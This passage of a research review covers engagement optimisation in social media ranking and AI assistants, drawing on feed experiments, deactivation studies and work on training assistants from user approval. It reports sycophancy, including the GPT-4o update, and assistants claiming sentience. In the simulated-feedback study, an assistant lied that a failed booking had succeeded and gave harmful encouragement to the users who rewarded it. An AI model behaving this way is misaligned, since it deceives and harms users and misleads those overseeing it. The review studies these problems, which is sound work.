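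The disagreement can change whether a long session counts as good for Ruth. At *p* = 0.8, she watches four more videos than her reflective side wants, which reduces her utility from 5 to 1. If she gets half a point of pleasure from each extra video and that pleasure counts, her utility is 3. If she gets more than a point from each, the extra videos are good for her. But if she wants the next video without liking it, as in the studies of wanting and liking, her utility stays at 1. A developer therefore needs to know whether Ruth enjoys the extra time as well as whether she later regrets it. The developer would still have to decide how much authority to give her reflection.

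### What carries over to a chat assistant

Many conversations with an assistant have a natural end, unlike a feed. If the assistant fixes Ruth's report in one reply, *v* is high for that reply and *q* is low because she has what she came for. OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". Shirali similarly distinguishes an engineer who wants a quick answer from a student who benefits from a long lesson. A therapy chatbot is a harder case, since constant validation could prolong conversations while delaying progress.

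The evidence on conversation length is limited. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) examined 107 people who used a goal-setting chatbot for about 22 minutes on average. Neither session length nor the number of messages predicted their later progress. With so few people, the study could have missed a weak relationship, and the researchers didn't assign people to longer or shorter conversations.

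Some replies seem to be moreish. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. Such messages may prolong conversations, or they may be more common among people who would have kept talking anyway. The logs came from people caught in delusional spirals, so typical users may respond differently. Training could still reinforce whatever keeps people talking. An assistant also has more ways to be moreish than a feed does, because it writes new replies for each user instead of choosing among existing items.

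Developers select assistants for engagement. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a tool that Meta researchers built to predict how changes to a chat assistant would affect engagement over seven days. Part of the tool estimates how likely a user is to start a new session within six hours of ending one. In 113 comparisons from later experiments, the tool predicted a rise or fall 75 times. It was right 58 of those times, and engagement never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the prediction. The team uses the tool to choose among versions of a model during training and to adjust system prompts.

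Predicting engagement this well doesn't show whether the engagement is good for users. Ruth may come back within six hours because the first answer was wrong. A short session may mean she finished her report or gave up on the assistant. To tell the difference, the developer has to find out whether she ended up with a report she could use.

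## What experiments on social media feeds found

Instagram and Twitter moved away from chronological feeds in 2016, and most large social media platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement. This has let researchers test, on thousands of users, whether people value what they engage with and what happens when a feed changes or disappears.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter with 806 users over about two weeks in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets in each person's personalized feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, shuffled the two sets together, and asked the person questions about every tweet. They needed the recent tweets as a baseline because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry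 tweets under any ranking. Comparing the two sets removes most of that effect, but not all of it, since people also follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the tweets the algorithm chose, but also slightly happier. The researchers had correctly predicted that the personalized feed would make people happier, but they had also expected it to make them less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms for retention, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back.

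Milli and colleagues also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets in the chronological feed, a very small difference. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

The effect on use was much larger. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users whom Twitter had kept on the chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. So ranking by engagement got people to read far more tweets, but the tweets it selected were not ones they wanted much more. However, people may open an app for one excellent post in thirty, which would hardly show up in an average over the first ten.

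### Ranking by what people say they want

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, as opposed to what their behavior suggests. Milli and colleagues built a feed from stated preferences using the roughly twenty tweets shown to each person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own, and it made readers happier.

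One drawback was that almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. People had mostly asked to see less hostility toward their own side, and that fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. The researchers also tried breaking ties between tweets with the same score by putting the less hostile one first instead of picking at random. That greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side.

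In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied how people explain the difference between what they click and what they want. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but hadn't engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

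The study can't show how common this mismatch is, because it covers 20 people and the researchers deliberately left out anyone without a mismatch. Their criterion for a mismatch was also easy to meet. A person qualified by engaging with low-quality news after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving one coin is weak evidence that someone wants to avoid a type of post.

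In interviews, 20 participants each built a feed for one of three invented users, such as a young conservative, from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds put trustworthy sources at the top and resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did. Unlike the feeds that Milli and colleagues simulated, they also kept a mix of political views. But these participants were choosing for somebody else and explaining their choices to an interviewer, while the Twitter users were saying what they wanted for themselves. People may think a varied feed is right in general and still not want to read their opponents' posts. If so, what users say they want depends on whether a company asks them what a good feed would be for someone else or what they want in their own.

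### What a two-week test misses

Cunningham and colleagues' review came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. Much of its public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents and companies' own statements, so outsiders can't check most of the analysis. The review is still the best source on effects that take months or years to appear, because few people outside the companies can run experiments for that long.

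In one of these experiments, Facebook randomly selected some users and ranked their feeds with fewer quality filters. The most important filters targeted clickbait and sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

When YouTube began to demote videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking.

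Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week test. On engagement alone, a test that short would have favored removing Facebook's filters and probably rejected YouTube's change. In both cases low-quality material led to more engagement at first and less later, much as clickbait does in the models of a disillusioned reader. The public accounts don't explain why engagement fell over time. People may have trusted the feed less, grown bored or found something better to do.

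Longer experiments don't always produce evidence against ranking by engagement. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and these users spent less time on the platform throughout. When Facebook and Instagram tried such feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But the regular feeds also used quality filters, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement. Workshop participants concluded that engagement is a good predictor of retention and that other signals can improve on it.

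### What surveys add

One of those signals is the item survey, which asks a user about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used answers like these in ranking. Engagement data is biased because a small share of people often produces most of the clicks and comments, but a platform can avoid this bias by surveying a random sample of users. A survey can also distinguish between reactions that look the same in a log. For example, a person who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the dress.

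Few people answer surveys, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. A prediction for one person and post is therefore unreliable, but the predictions can still improve a ranking over millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question as an added factor in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

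Survey wording changes the results considerably. Platforms found that people answer "do you like this post?" differently from "is this post good for the world?" People also tend to choose fours and fives on five-point scales, which is why YouTube once offered a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey can therefore reflect the company's view of good content as well as the user's.

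Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. If this is true, companies have a commercial reason to ask people what they want. They would also have less reason to keep a question that doesn't predict retention, even if it better measures how users are doing.

Facebook's own data suggest that satisfaction with a product can rise without a detectable change in wellbeing. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5% relative to users who kept the old ranking, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months.

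### Paying people to leave

The most direct way to test whether a platform benefits its loyal users is to take it away from some of them. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to give up Facebook for four weeks. Of the 61% who named a price below $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $102 to deactivate their accounts. The rest kept using Facebook as usual.

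Deactivation freed up about an hour a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarized views on policy. Their wellbeing, measured by questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Their answers to short text messages during the day also suggested improvement, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

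About 80% of those who had deactivated agreed that it had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group. But the median user had wanted $100 to go without Facebook for the first four weeks, and a month away lowered the price people asked for another four weeks by at most 14%. Hedonists would give more weight to the improvement in mood, and simple desire theorists would give more weight to the price. Allcott and colleagues don't choose between the two measures. They note that surveys of wellbeing may leave out things people care about, and that the prices people name are easy to manipulate. Either way, most of these people would have counted as perfectly retained users before the experiment, even though they were slightly worse off than they could have been.

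A much larger study followed in 2020, in partnership with Meta. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of each group to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the others for only the first of those weeks. Everyone deactivated for at least a week, so all participants knew the study was about deactivation, and any difference comes from the five extra weeks. Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants has the same design.

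An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many outcomes tested. The Facebook improvement would move a user from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile. It is about 22% of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness.

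Tracking software on some participants' phones recorded which apps they used. Leaving Facebook reduced use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes, because people moved to other apps. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. So little of the improvement in mood can have come from spending more time with friends or offline, at least for Instagram. The researchers think it came mostly from Facebook and Instagram being worse for people's mood than the apps that replaced them.

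Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all participants had been willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. The most attached users are therefore probably missing, as in the AI trial. The study also can't show what would happen if all of a person's friends left at the same time.

### Habit and self-control

If people feel slightly better without a platform, why don't they use it less? In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested two possible reasons in an experiment on roughly 2,000 American adults. One is habit, which Becker and Murphy call reinforcement. The researchers paid some people to cut down for a limited time, and they were still using less after the payments ended, as would be expected if their habit had weakened.

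The other reason is a lack of self-control. The researchers let some people limit their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. People who were already spending the amount of time they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit. People also seemed not to account for habit formation and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems, which counts against Becker and Murphy's claim that people foresee their addictions and choose them anyway.

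Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model and on an assumption shared with the two-selves model, that a person's reflective choices are the ones that count. Someone who rejects that assumption still has to explain why so many people chose to restrict their own use.

Adding a settings menu may not solve the problem. On most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop, only a few percent of people used any controls over their feed apart from following accounts. Meta found in 2021 that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The difference shows how much the company's choice of default matters, though neither figure shows what people would prefer after thinking about it.

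### Five alternative feeds for six months

Most people won't leave a platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better ranking could help people who stay. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to have one of five algorithms change them. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers chose three of the algorithms through a competition judged by experts and added two of their own.

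Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts and sent it to the researchers' server, which returned an altered version. The comparison group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that a slower feed couldn't explain any differences between the groups. People completed surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January.

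Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second version also moved down insults and moral outrage. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, such as one about a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

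| Algorithm | Polarization | Reported experience | Wellbeing | Minutes per day | Likes, shares and other actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | +0.06 | +0.64* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
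| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30* | −0.55* |

The first three columns of numbers are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

Across all five algorithms, a combined index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small effect but significant at the 5% level. On a scale from 0 to 100, people normally rated their own party's voters about 40 points more warmly than the other party's, and this gap shrank by about 1.5 points. That small change is equivalent to undoing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but it was not significant at the 5% level on its own.

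The new feeds barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Platforms may therefore be able to change their rankings without losing much of users' time, and the increase on X suggests that its own algorithm wasn't maximizing time spent.

Users' reports of their experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions covered the previous two weeks and asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the result in one place as fewer positive experiences and in another as more negative ones, and a combined score can't distinguish between them. The paper suggests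 that the team hadn't tested the feeds on users enough beforehand, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". Either explanation would fit the table, where Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline.

People using the Challenging Stereotypes algorithm liked, shared and commented about 11% more than average, yet reported worse experiences. People using Diverse Approval did so about 9% less and spent less time on the platforms, but their reported experience hardly changed. A company choosing between the two by engagement would have picked the one that users found worse. Because the experiment tested five algorithms on many outcomes, some of these differences may be due to chance, so the comparison needs repeating.

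Stray and colleagues found almost no change in wellbeing, which they measured by asking how often in the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The average effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and no single algorithm significantly raised or lowered wellbeing.

### How much the null results show

The standard error was 0.019, so the true average effect on wellbeing probably lies between −0.040 and +0.034 standard deviations. The sample was therefore large enough to rule out an average improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook, but the result doesn't show that ranking has no effect on wellbeing.

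The experiment's weakness was that the extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms, while most social media use happens on phones. In the 2020 study, removing 37 minutes a day of Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060. If the effect were proportional to time, removing all 8.5 minutes would improve it by about 0.014, and the extension only rearranged or replaced some of the posts. Detecting an effect of 0.014 reliably would take roughly fifteen times as many people. This estimate is crude, and the two studies used different questions, but it suggests the experiment would probably have found no effect even if ranking mattered as much as having the platform at all. Also, none of the five algorithms was designed to improve wellbeing.

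The deactivation results measure the net effect of everything in a feed, so a change in ranking could help more than deactivation does. Suppose news from friends improves a user's mood by 0.10 standard deviations and everything else worsens it by 0.16. Closing the account would help by 0.06, but an algorithm that kept the news from friends and removed the rest would help by 0.16. Nobody has estimated these two effects separately.

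Facebook's survey of 100,000 people is harder to dismiss because the company could change the feed itself. If the groups with the old and new rankings were of similar size, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. But it tested only one change, and Facebook's idea of a meaningful interaction may not have been what users needed. Other large changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. The ranking changes companies usually consider are therefore unlikely to have large effects on the average user's wellbeing within a few months.

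Effects on particular groups could still be large. A change that improved wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations for one user in ten and did nothing for the rest would have an average effect of 0.03, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could have missed. Leaving Instagram had its largest estimated effect, 0.111, on women aged 18 to 24, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People who worry about social media and mental health mostly worry about groups like this one rather than the average adult.

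Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. If everyone's feed favored calmer posts, journalists and politicians might write more of them, and friends might pass on less outrage. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to make their results larger on a real platform. That is plausible, but the effects could also make the results smaller, for example if writers learned to imitate whatever the new algorithm promoted.

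Platforms have had more success with narrow aims. At the 2024 workshop, one platform reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to improve teenagers' general wellbeing. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no measurable effect on wellbeing. A wellbeing survey would probably not help a developer choose between two versions of Ruth's assistant. It would be more useful to ask about something specific that the two versions might change.

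## Training assistants on users' approval

People's judgments of individual replies are more specific than wellbeing surveys and far more numerous. Developers use them to train assistants as well as to test them.

### How a verdict becomes behavior

A chat assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers first train it to imitate good answers and then train it on people's judgments. In the usual method, a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model (or preference model), learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score *R*, and developers fit the scores to the choices with this formula:

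probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))</sup>)

Suppose a user asks whether she was right to shout at a friend. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer a reply that takes her side and 30 prefer one that suggests apologizing. The reward model matches this split by scoring the first reply 0.85 points higher. The assistant then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common.

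This last step exaggerates what the raters wanted. If the assistant writes supportive and candid replies equally often, and the system always keeps the higher-scoring of two attempts, it keeps a supportive reply 75% of the time. With five attempts, that rises to 97%. The 30 raters who preferred candor end up with almost no influence. Developers usually limit this effect by penalizing a model for drifting far from its starting point.

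Raters judge a reply within minutes of reading it, before its long-term effects are known. The reward model learns to predict those judgments, so its score predicts immediate approval. If Ruth takes the supportive advice and her friend has stopped speaking to her by March, none of the numbers used in training change. Raters also judge a reply after it has influenced them, which is why Carroll and colleagues likened this training to their final-reward objective.

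### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or good advice. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

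OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

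OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behavior looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch tracked sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. That was weak evidence, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users' response was positive.

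OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the following weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users' later judgments would help if they came to see through the flattery, but would help less if a year of it had changed what they expected from a conversation. OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. That policy would have stopped this update if managers had trusted their testers.

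### Why people approve of agreement

Users can dislike obvious flattery and still reward a subtler kind. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

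The researchers also used 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of them. When the models did take a clear side, they endorsed the act in 47% of replies, so they openly endorsed roughly one act in ten overall.

Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

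| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Rated quality | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, labeled human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The figures are the estimated effects of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales. "Willing to repair" covers apologizing, trying to make things better and changing one's own behavior. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had read the critical version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one.

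A friendlier tone didn't change how much the replies swayed people's judgment of the dispute. Telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't change this either, although they trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human. So a warning label probably wouldn't protect Ruth. Supportive replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

These experiments provide limited evidence about how people react to ordinary candor. In the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They were therefore comparing an assistant that took the user's side with one that took the other side, and some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of being scolded. They left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies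 as support. They also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows which participants owed an apology. They measured intentions after a single conversation, so they can't show whether any friendships suffered.

Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, raised another objection in a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, so the judgments of strangers online may be the wrong standard. Cheng and colleagues replied that people often want an outside opinion, and that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Strangers are a fair standard if Ruth wants a neutral verdict, but on a lonely evening she may want what a friend would say. The study did not measure how often friends take each other's side.

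Whatever the right standard is, a reward model trained on these participants' ratings would learn to score the supportive replies higher.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already trained models on the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), whereas Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings. Williams's team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and scored each conversation. The researchers trained the assistant to imitate the best-scoring conversations and avoid the worst, then repeated the process with the new version.

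Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The assistant learned to encourage simulated users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement and rewarded it. In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

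Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs. The researchers therefore made only some users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning willing to give high ratings to harmful replies. When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognize them from cues in their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

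Suppose, for example, that 98 of 100 users give 1 point to honest advice and nothing to encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 points, but an assistant that can tell the users apart can earn 100 by encouraging the other two. The developer would see average approval rise by 2%, which looks like a modest improvement. Training on paid raters' approval carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. A long-horizon assistant that remembers a year of Ruth's conversations would have far more information about her than these models had about their users.

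The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and started discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

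The simulation shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies. The researchers wrote the rules that decided which simulated users would, so the results don't show how many real users do. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The effect of longer horizons also remains unclear, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two.

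### How people rated disempowering conversations

Later evidence from real users partly supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's assistant Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

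Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) could badly distort a user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In one recurring pattern, users repeatedly asked what to text a romantic interest and sent Claude's wording nearly unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

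The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. People who had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's words or moral verdicts gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But people who had taken on false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Collecting ratings later might therefore reveal a regretted text message but not a delusion, because a deluded user doesn't know anything has gone wrong.

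The drop in ratings among people who had acted is partly a result of the method, since the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign that someone had acted. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would reinforce the pattern. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. That is better than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a reward model that protected users would have picked disempowering answers less often than chance.

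Reducing flattery may not be enough. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, yet disempowerment potential rose over the year of rated conversations, for reasons it can't identify. Users mostly asked for the responses they got, with questions like "what should I do?", and Claude complied. The study also looked at each conversation separately. An assistant that drafts one difficult message for Ruth helps her, and only a record of many months would show that she had stopped writing her own.

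### What developers say and what they measure

The leading developers say they don't want any of this. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. OpenAI also says its goal for ChatGPT "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well". Anthropic says in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their genuine interest.

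Companies' disclosures about their measurements are less reassuring. In its accounts of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI listed thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the measures in its user trials, and it separately tracks how often people return. These measure whether people like ChatGPT and keep using it. OpenAI promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure it.

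Anthropic says it decides which replies are appropriate by combining people's feedback with training data based on its own view of Claude's ideal character. This reduces the influence of raw approval and relies more on the company's judgment, which users can't easily inspect. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers write questions about a sample of conversations, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back, and Claude reads the conversations and answers. This method could test a company's claims about sycophancy, but in the pilot Anthropic picked the researchers and its own model does the grading. When the *Science* study came out, Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies whose models were tested in the study had commented on it directly.

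A company's business model affects what it gains from users' approval. OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its goals with users', because people who get real help will pay for more of it. A flat fee does weaken the incentive to prolong conversations. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month and each session costs the company 10 cents to run. The company keeps $17 if she has 30 sessions and $10 if she has 100, so extra sessions lose it money unless they make her more likely to renew. If advertisers paid 15 cents a session instead, the company would gain 5 cents from every extra session, whether or not it helped her. But under a subscription, the company still earns the same fee if Ruth renews because she can no longer write a report alone.

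### The case for approval

Approval is still useful for training. Users provide huge amounts of it for free, while paid raters are expensive and don't know what the user needed. Approval can also help an assistant suit people whose tastes differ from the developer's.

Training on approval also respects users' judgment. A developer who overrules Ruth's thumbs-up replaces her opinion with that of someone who knows much less about her life. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings in their study might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. People hand decisions to doctors and accountants without losing control of their lives, and a user who asks for a finished message may prefer to spend the time on something else.

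The case for training on approval is strongest for tasks users can check immediately. Programmers can run their code, and Ruth can see whether a chart has the right figures. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Software made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so immediate approval may be a reasonable training signal for a large share of what people do with assistants.

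Asking for a rating immediately only works if the user can see the result. The simulated booking assistant, for example, earned approval for tickets it hadn't bought. A developer could fix that case by asking for the rating after the trip. It is harder to decide when Ruth should rate advice about a friendship, because the advice may look good for months, and she may never learn what her friend would have said if she had called.

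## What happens to people who use assistants for weeks or months

Several research teams have now followed users for a month. The most direct test of adaptation to an AI is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In it, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked liking and wanting separately while people talked to the same assistant every weekday.

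### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes each weekday, and about nine in ten completed the trial. The researchers varied how strongly the model encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

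They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the steering vector is another such list, trained to make relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers and less likely when subtracted. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the model, with 0 leaving its behavior unchanged. They used steering rather than a simpler written instruction to be friendly because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although that test used slightly stronger settings than the trial.

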